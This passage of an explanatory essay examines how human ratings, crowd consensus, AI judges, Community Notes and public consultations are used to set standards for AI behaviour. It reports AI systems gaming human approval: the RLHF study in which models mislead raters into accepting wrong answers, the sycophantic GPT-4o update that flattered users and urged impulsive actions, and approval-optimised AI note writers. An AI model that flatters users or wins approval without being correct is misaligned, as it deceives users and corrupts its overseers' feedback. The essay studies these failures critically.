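*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, introduced Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. They trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments from existing datasets. They reported accuracy of up to 92.1%, as judged by crowdworkers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 without special training.

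That score measures agreement with the crowd, because crowd judgments supplied both the training labels and the test answers. If the crowd had been the 950 people in the attic example, Delphi would have scored higher by overlooking the servants' cold. A high score shows that the model predicts such people's judgments well, including judgments about actions that were not in its training data, which was a technical achievement at the time.

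Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that averaging crowdworkers' judgments tends to reproduce majority views, which are not correct just because most people hold them. They also objected that a system that answers "it's wrong" is giving a moral verdict, even if its developers only meant to describe what people think.

Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that described people's judgments and that nobody should use it for moral advice. They added a notice to the public demo that its answers were extrapolated from a survey of US crowdworkers. Their 2025 journal version, *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment*, describes Delphi as predicting the moral judgments of US participants and acknowledges its limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. It also draws on John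 Rawls's 1951 proposal that moral theory should start from the considered judgments of competent people, and it recommends combining such judgments with explicit principles.

This reply gives up the constitutive claim, which was most of what Talat and colleagues were attacking. The 92.1% is unobjectionable as a measure of prediction, but few people who typed a question into the demo can have wanted to know how a US crowdworker would answer it. The appeal to Rawls is less convincing, because he counted only the judgments of people who knew the relevant facts, thought about the case carefully and had nothing to gain from the answer. Quick labels from paid crowdworkers don't obviously meet those conditions.

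### Approval of wrong answers

Training a model for human approval may make approval a less reliable sign of correctness. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers, before and after RLHF, on questions about long passages and on programming problems, all with known correct answers. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems.

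The researchers could calculate those figures only because they had an answer key, and the Churchill pair has none. If training made replies about Churchill more persuasive without making them better, approval would rise in the same way, and the developer would see only the rise. The experiment shows that higher approval after training is weak evidence of better answers. It doesn't show that training on contested labels makes replies more persuasive without improving them, and raters with more time might have caught more of the mistakes.

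### Choosing whose votes count

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, tracks who disagreed as well as how much. Unlike distributional preference learning, it predicts the label each rater in the dataset would give a new item.

Before using the system, the developer specifies a jury. For a filter that removes abusive comments, the jury might be 12 people, half of them women and a third of them Black, since both groups are frequent targets of abuse. The system draws raters who fit that description from the dataset, predicts how each would label the comment and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries so that the result doesn't depend on one draw. In a test, juries chosen by people who might use such a system changed 14% of the classifications.

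A majority label also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to do the rating. Jury learning makes the developer choose the members openly, so critics can object to the choice, but the method doesn't determine which jury is right. A jury of historians and a jury of ordinary users might reach opposite verdicts on Churchill, and each verdict would accurately predict what that group thinks. Accurate predictions also require enough labels from each person. In Ali and colleagues' data, each participant rated only five replies, which is very little data for predicting individual judgments when members of the same group disagree so much.

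### Replacing raters with AI judges

AI judges now do much of the work that human raters used to do. Developers usually test them by measuring how often they match the majority human label, so anything the majority missed becomes part of the standard for the judge. This test also has no obvious passing score, because individual humans don't always match the majority either.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a more careful comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one rater and checks, for each item, whether the AI judge or the omitted rater agrees with more of the remaining raters. The AI beats the omitted rater if it does better or about as well across the items, with a small allowance because it is cheaper. The researcher repeats this for every rater, and the AI passes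 if it beats at least half of them.

If four of the five Churchill raters had chosen A, an AI judge that chose A would tie with those four and beat the fifth, while a judge that chose B would lose to the four and tie with the fifth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with a fixed set of answers, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score. The test therefore assumes that the group's shared view is the right target and that the raters are a suitable group. If all of them prefer confident replies, an AI judge can pass by sharing that preference.

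The original test also needs the same raters to label many of the same items, which preference datasets rarely provide. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the AI's label and check whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. The AI passes if they can be confident that disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, has grown by less than 10%.

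One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. With the default prompt, models passed the test in 71 of 201 cases. The test worked well on a set of photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Contested labels have no such check. On Scruples, a dataset in the study that contains moral judgments of real-life anecdotes, agreement among humans was 0.38, and it rose to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels replaced one person's. Omar and colleagues suggest that an AI that raises agreement may be a better choice than another human from the same pool, but on a moral question its answers may only be more conventional than those of the person it replaced.

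The researchers acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the AI shares with the humans, and that when human agreement is below about 0.1, even an AI that answers at random can pass. In a simulation with a large and a small group that held different views, an AI that followed the large group usually passed, and one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated. The same can happen with real raters. On the chatbot safety conversations in DICES, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they tested each of 13 demographic groups separately, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

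Separate tests reveal that kind of mismatch, but only for groups the developer has recorded. Omar and colleagues also offer a version in which the AI fails if it makes the labels much more consistent, since that would hide real differences among people. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report in *Rating Roulette* that an AI judge's own ratings can also be inconsistent across repeated runs.

### When several ratings are defensible

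Even a perfect record of human votes can be a misleading standard if raters had to choose one answer when they thought two were reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual forced choice with a "response set", in which raters tick every answer they consider reasonable.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people judging whether a reply is toxic, 40 think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 30 think either is. If those last 30 say "no" when they have to choose, the vote is 60 to 40 against calling the reply toxic, even though 70 people consider "yes" reasonable. An AI judge that says "yes" in such cases would look inaccurate, while one that shared the raters' habit of saying "no" when in doubt would look excellent.

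Guerdan and colleagues prove that the number of raters who found both answers reasonable can't be determined from forced choices alone, even if nobody makes a mistake. Developers can instead let raters select every answer they find reasonable (a response set), or add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings per item without it.

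The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports tests on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected with the usual forced-choice method performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Both methods still use people's judgments as the standard. With response sets, the developer also has to decide how many people must find "toxic" reasonable before the chatbot withholds a reply. If the cut-off were half, the chatbot would withhold the reply in the example, although most people voted that it wasn't toxic.

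### Where models match people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges trained on human text reproduce human disagreement along with human opinion. It used 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. The researchers had a model rewrite the posts to remove signs of the forum, then asked ten language models to judge each one as many times as people had commented on it. If 60% of people judged the behaviour acceptable and a model did so in 90% of its answers, the gap was 0.30.

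The best single models had an average gap of 0.25. The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed but rose to about 0.34 where people were almost evenly divided. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of 0.05 when people split 95–5 and 0.45 when they split 55–45. The models weren't quite that consistent, but Russo and colleagues found that they often settled on one verdict for dilemmas that divided people, where tossing a coin would have matched the human split much better.

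The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Prompting the models with sets of values that people had cited on similar topics improved their match with human judgments by 64%.

This is a good reason not to use one model's verdict as a stand-in for public opinion on a divisive question. It is less clear that a chatbot should imitate the split. A user who asks once gets one answer, so a chatbot that matched a 55–45 division perfectly would in effect choose its answer at random. It would inform the user better by explaining that people disagree and why. AI judges, by contrast, usually have to pick a winner. On divisive prompts, for example, WildBench's judge always preferred compliance to refusal.

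### A moral reference made by models

If one model is too narrow, several together might do better. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a moral reference from the pooled scores of several language models. Each model scored the behaviour in 42,501 dilemmas from the same forum for acceptability, from 0 to 1, under five approaches to ethics, including utilitarianism and deontology (the ethics of duty).

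The method extends Dawid and Skene's to continuous scores. It gives more weight to models whose scores clearly and consistently separate acceptable from unacceptable cases. But it learns which cases are acceptable from the models themselves, without using human verdicts.

Yuan and colleagues then adjusted Llama 2 13B, a model that often disagreed with the pool, by retraining its internal representations of the words for the two theories on which it differed most. On a scale from 0 to 100, its agreement with the pool rose from 38 to 59 for deontology and from 42 to 50 for utilitarianism. They take such an improvement as a sign that the pooled view contains coherent moral knowledge, but this evidence is weak because a model can learn a consistent prejudice just as easily. When they pooled four Llama models that disagreed widely, the retraining made agreement worse, so the method doesn't create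 consensus where there is none.

The larger problem is that the models are not independent. Developers train them on much of the same public text, including a great deal of Reddit, as Russo and colleagues point out. Yet the calculation multiplies the models' evidence together as if each had reached its score independently. If two models' scores each make "acceptable" twice as likely as "unacceptable", the combined odds become four to one. But if the second model learned the same habit from the same pages, the odds should stay at two to one. By the formula for correlated raters, five models whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent models.

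Russo and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. Pooling all their models reduced the average gap with human judgments only from 0.25 to 0.22, and on the most divided dilemmas the gap was still about 0.30. Yuan and colleagues tested their method against an unreliable member by adding a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. A simple average followed the fake model closely, but their method largely ignored it. Random errors are easy to detect, though, because they don't match the other models' errors, whereas a bias that every model had picked up from the same forum would look like reliability.

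Yuan and colleagues say that they aim for coherence rather than correctness, and that people facing a moral dilemma often want a reference point instead of the truth. Pooled scores may serve that modest aim. But a person who consults such a reference would reasonably assume that several separate sources had considered the question, although those sources may all have learned from the same strangers' comments.

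## Evidence from deployed systems and public consultations

In a training experiment, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Companies seldom do this with a product already in use, so the record of a deployed system usually lacks a control group. Such a record can show that a failure is possible and which checks missed it, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the failure.

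### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the new version was too sycophantic. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

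OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

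An invented example shows how the weight given to a new signal can change which reply wins. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

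Before OpenAI released the new version, the automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers were less comfortable. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, but they disliked the change in tone and said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it decided to release the new version based on the positive test results despite the testers' concerns.

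OpenAI's A/B test couldn't serve as an independent standard for the update, because its A/B tests measure success partly by thumbs ratings and the company had trained the updated model on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test. The test had a control group, and may still have correctly measured whether users liked the new version.

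The episode doesn't establish that the thumbs signal was to blame. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, released several changes together, and doesn't report training a version without the new signal. The testers' warning is also hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't say how often their earlier concerns proved right. If they had felt uneasy about many earlier updates that turned out fine, their unease about this one was weak evidence.

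This is also not strictly a case of rater consensus going wrong, because OpenAI added up users' approval without measuring whether people agreed. Someone who clicks thumbs-up is rating a reply to their own message, usually with no second reply to compare, and nobody else rates the same reply. But as with majority labels, OpenAI went from "most people liked it" to "it is better". It later rejected that step by appealing to a different standard, its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy.

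In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, rely more on hands-on testing and let some users opt in to early trials of new versions. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems even when the A/B results were good.

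### Paid raters who use AI

OpenAI relies on contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies, as well as on users' clicks. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that the contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of replies. In one guide, the desired style is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves the contractor to decide where warmth becomes flattery.

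The following week, Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do this sort of work, according to two of the three contractors he interviewed about those projects. One admitted using AI and showed him what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the people he spoke to, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it. These accounts don't establish how common the practice was, or how many contractors used AI for their ratings rather than just the written comments.

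Contractors who use chatbots to do their rating are difficult to catch. According to one internal document, reviewers should not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead. Signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Most of these appear only in written text, so a contractor who asked a chatbot which reply was better, clicked on its choice and wrote the critique themselves would show few of them.

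Copying of this kind makes raters less independent and can make their labels look better. Suppose two raters who judge for themselves agree on 60% of comparisons, and each agrees with a chatbot 60% of the time. Now half the raters start copying the chatbot, which always gives the same answer to the same question. Two raters picked at random have a one-in-four chance of both being copiers, who always agree. Overall agreement rises to 70% (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6), though fewer people have considered the replies. Copiers would agree with other raters 80% of the time on average and honest raters only 60%, so a developer who dismissed the raters with the lowest agreement would mostly dismiss honest ones.

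### How Community Notes scores agreement

Community Notes, on the social network X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The program began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced that rule. It predicts each rating like this:

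predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the global mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's term, which is higher for lenient raters.
- i_n is the note's own term, its helpfulness once everything else has been taken into account.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

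A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The program estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings, since raters don't state their politics. In practice, negative estimates correspond to the left and positive estimates to the right.

The program chooses terms that make its predictions fit the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on the first three terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the program attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can, and only the remaining support counts toward the note's own term. X shows a note when that term reaches 0.40, subject to further conditions.

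Suppose 100 equally lenient people rate two notes. Of these raters, 80 have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and the global mean is 0.2.

| Note | "Helpful" votes from the 80 | "Helpful" votes from the 20 | Total | Note's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0.27 |
| Broadly liked | 50 | 20 | 70 | 0.54 |

Without the penalties, a note's term would be the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the global mean. That is (1 + 0)/2 − 0.2 = 0.30 for the partisan note and (0.625 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 0.61 for the other. The penalties reduce these to 0.27 and 0.54. X would show only the second note, even though the partisan note had ten more supporters, because the 20 people on one side together count about as much as the 80 on the other.

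Under this method, an extra "helpful" vote can lower a note's score, as Laprevotte (2026) shows in *Needs More Ratings*. In the example, the model's predicted rating of the partisan note is already about 0.7 for someone with a viewpoint of +1, so a "helpful" vote from that person leaves only 0.3 to credit to the note itself. Since 0.3 is below the 0.40 threshold, a similar vote could pull a note from just above the threshold to below it.

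The penalty also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to pass. After allowing for leniency and viewpoint, a note with 100 ratings needs an average of about 0.44 per rating, while a note with ten needs about 0.76. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every other condition in a reconstruction of the main scoring program. About a third had high enough ratings but too few of them, and many of these notes were unlikely to get more.

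If the disagreement about Churchill followed the viewpoints the program had estimated, both replies might fall short of the threshold. X can handle that by showing no note, but a chatbot has to reply somehow, and even a refusal to discuss Churchill would favor some raters over others.

### What the notes get right, and what never appears

Twitter tested the new scoring method in randomised surveys. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the figure was 22%, the same as for all the notes in the survey. Twitter was using this survey to choose among several methods, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. In a new survey the following April, the figure for the chosen method was 26%, though Twitter also set a lower threshold for including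 notes in that survey. The clearest gain was in appeal across parties. Compared with the baselines, Republicans rated the notes about ten percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about three.

The surveys don't show that the notes were true, since a persuasive false note could also make people doubt a tweet. As evidence of accuracy, X's own team cites a study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. However, vaccine claims are easier to check against published research than many political claims.

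*Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Of the posts that Grok judged false, 25.4% received a note flagging them as misleading, and X displayed at least one such note on 27.5% of those. Of the posts that Grok judged true, 10.0% received such a note, and X displayed one on 15.5% of those. Overall, X displayed such a note on about 7% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true.

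The notes were much more common on posts that Grok considered false, though they were rare on both kinds. Three-quarters of the false posts had no such note for anyone to rate, so the requirement that raters agree explains only part of the shortage. Of the notes displayed on "true" posts, 37.4% dealt with framing, context or side details, so not all of them were mistakes. The reference standard is also only an AI verdict. X's own AI note writer runs on versions of Grok, so some of the match between notes and verdicts could come from related models producing similar judgments.

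The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research showing that accurate notes are less likely to be rated helpful when the subject is more polarising. It also reports that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one shown. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election that had accurate proposed notes, and found that X hadn't shown the note to all users on 74% of them. Before the 2026 midterms, the rating company NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims it studied, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure doesn't separate claims where raters disagreed about a note from claims where nobody wrote one.

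Agreement among raters also doesn't always last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Notes on politics and health were more likely to disappear, and notes on science and the economy were less likely to. Some of the notes that disappeared may have been wrong, and others may have lost support despite being right, but the change in ratings alone doesn't show which.

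Waiting for raters to agree delays publication. According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post already have. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it has broader support and weaker opposition than several notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule published 35,945 notes that X had not, but it published the notes that both methods selected a median of only 0.9 hours earlier. People sampled from the wider population of raters graded the additional notes about as highly as those that only X's method had published. Because the rule compares new notes with ones that raters already agreed on, any error that raters habitually share would carry over.

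### Rewarding raters for agreeing

Community Notes also uses agreement to decide which raters to trust. In the 2022 version, the program first estimated which notes were helpful, then kept only raters who had matched those verdicts at least 66% of the time. To prevent copying, it counted only ratings made before anyone could see the verdict. The 66% threshold and a similar rule for note authors removed about half of all raters.

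In September 2022, Twitter went further and made permission to write notes depend on whether a person's ratings matched the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared the months before and after the change. The share of raters on the less common side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle. Controversial subjects also attracted relatively fewer notes. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between matching viewpoints and a helpful rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

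Alimohammadi and colleagues think raters were anticipating the majority's verdict and adjusting their ratings to match. If so, the new rule made raters less independent, and their agreement therefore less informative. But we would expect the same fall in correlation if raters had started judging notes on their merits instead of by political side.

The before-and-after comparison can't show whether raters adapted to the new rule, because Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and the program was growing quickly. People who had been rating before the rule change shifted more than newcomers, which fits adaptation. However, newcomers never rated under the old rule, so they aren't a proper control group.

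In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about the earlier switch from counting votes to scoring agreement across viewpoints. They compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch, and found that the estimated positions of both became less polarised. But the estimates come from the scoring algorithm, which uses only ratings, so they can't show whether raters changed their minds or learned which ratings are rewarded. A better test would be to ask a random half of raters for judgments that had no effect on their privileges, and compare the two halves.

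### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write Community Notes, but people still do all the rating that determines which notes are displayed. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that in June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) points out that X runs the six AI accounts that dominate the system.

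In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in the centre all gave the AI notes better ratings on average. The advantage was about ten percentage points in the centre and shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right. Raters' comments suggested that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

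Even so, X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, the human note usually came first and collected more ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. A developer who judged quality by display rate would have wrongly concluded that the human notes were better.

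Both studies measure success by raters' approval, which X's writer is designed to win at every stage. X trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will approve of a draft, and a third can delete a published note after as few as three ratings if it looks likely to fail. This process resembles RLHF, which Wen and colleagues found can make output more convincing without making it more accurate, and it carries the same risk. Requiring approval from both sides should make partisan flattery less rewarding. It gives less protection against a calm note that cites a good source but misrepresents it, because readers on either side may not click the link.

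### Collective Constitutional AI

Public consultations ask people about the rules a model should follow rather than about its individual replies. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 US adults to help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train a model. They recruited the group to be representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

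Polis groups people by how they vote and favours statements that every group accepts. Wojcik and colleagues mention it as an earlier relative of their own method. Polis scores a statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, with a small correction for groups that cast few votes. Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300. A statement that 95% of the large group and 20% of the small group accept has 72.5% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement that 70% of each group accepts has less support overall, at 70%, but scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49.

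The voters formed two groups, which agreed about most statements. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, merged similar ones, and reworded the most widely accepted as principles for training. They left out statements that divided the groups, such as those about whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty. This is a defensible way to find common ground, but the constitution then gives the least guidance on the questions people disagree about most, and users will still ask the model those questions.

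About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one model on each constitution to find out what difference the rest made, a comparison that the GPT-4o case lacks. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age, race and disability.

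The lower bias is encouraging, but the test can't show that the public's principles were better where values conflict. The two constitutions also differed in wording and emphasis, so public involvement may not be the only reason for the result. The public constitution did not replace Anthropic's, but in 2024 the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude models.

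### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that a single default personality couldn't suit everyone and that it was exploring "democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves. In August 2025 it published the results of a consultation with more than 1,000 people from a range of countries. Participants ranked several replies to prompts on contested subjects and explained their choices.

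Unlike in Polis, agreement here meant that people's rankings of replies matched a ranking based on OpenAI's Model Spec. One of OpenAI's own models produced that ranking by judging how well the same replies followed the Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. This is evidence that its rules weren't far from what these people wanted, provided the model applied the Spec correctly. The comparison covers only the replies OpenAI chose to show them.

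Where people's rankings departed from the Spec, OpenAI drafted possible changes and its staff reviewed them. The company adopted some, mostly as clarifications, and rejected or postponed others, including looser rules on tailored political content and on erotica for adults. On questions that divided participants, it said that no single set of behaviours would suit everybody and suggested personalisation as part of the answer. Personalisation could work for the tone of a reply about Churchill, but it works less well for political persuasion, because the votes of people who choose a persuasive chatbot also affect people who would never choose one.

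OpenAI had good reason to keep a veto, since 1,000 survey respondents can't foresee every harm. OpenAI also chose the questions and decided which disagreements justified a change, so the consultation gave it evidence about public opinion but gave the public no authority over the rules.
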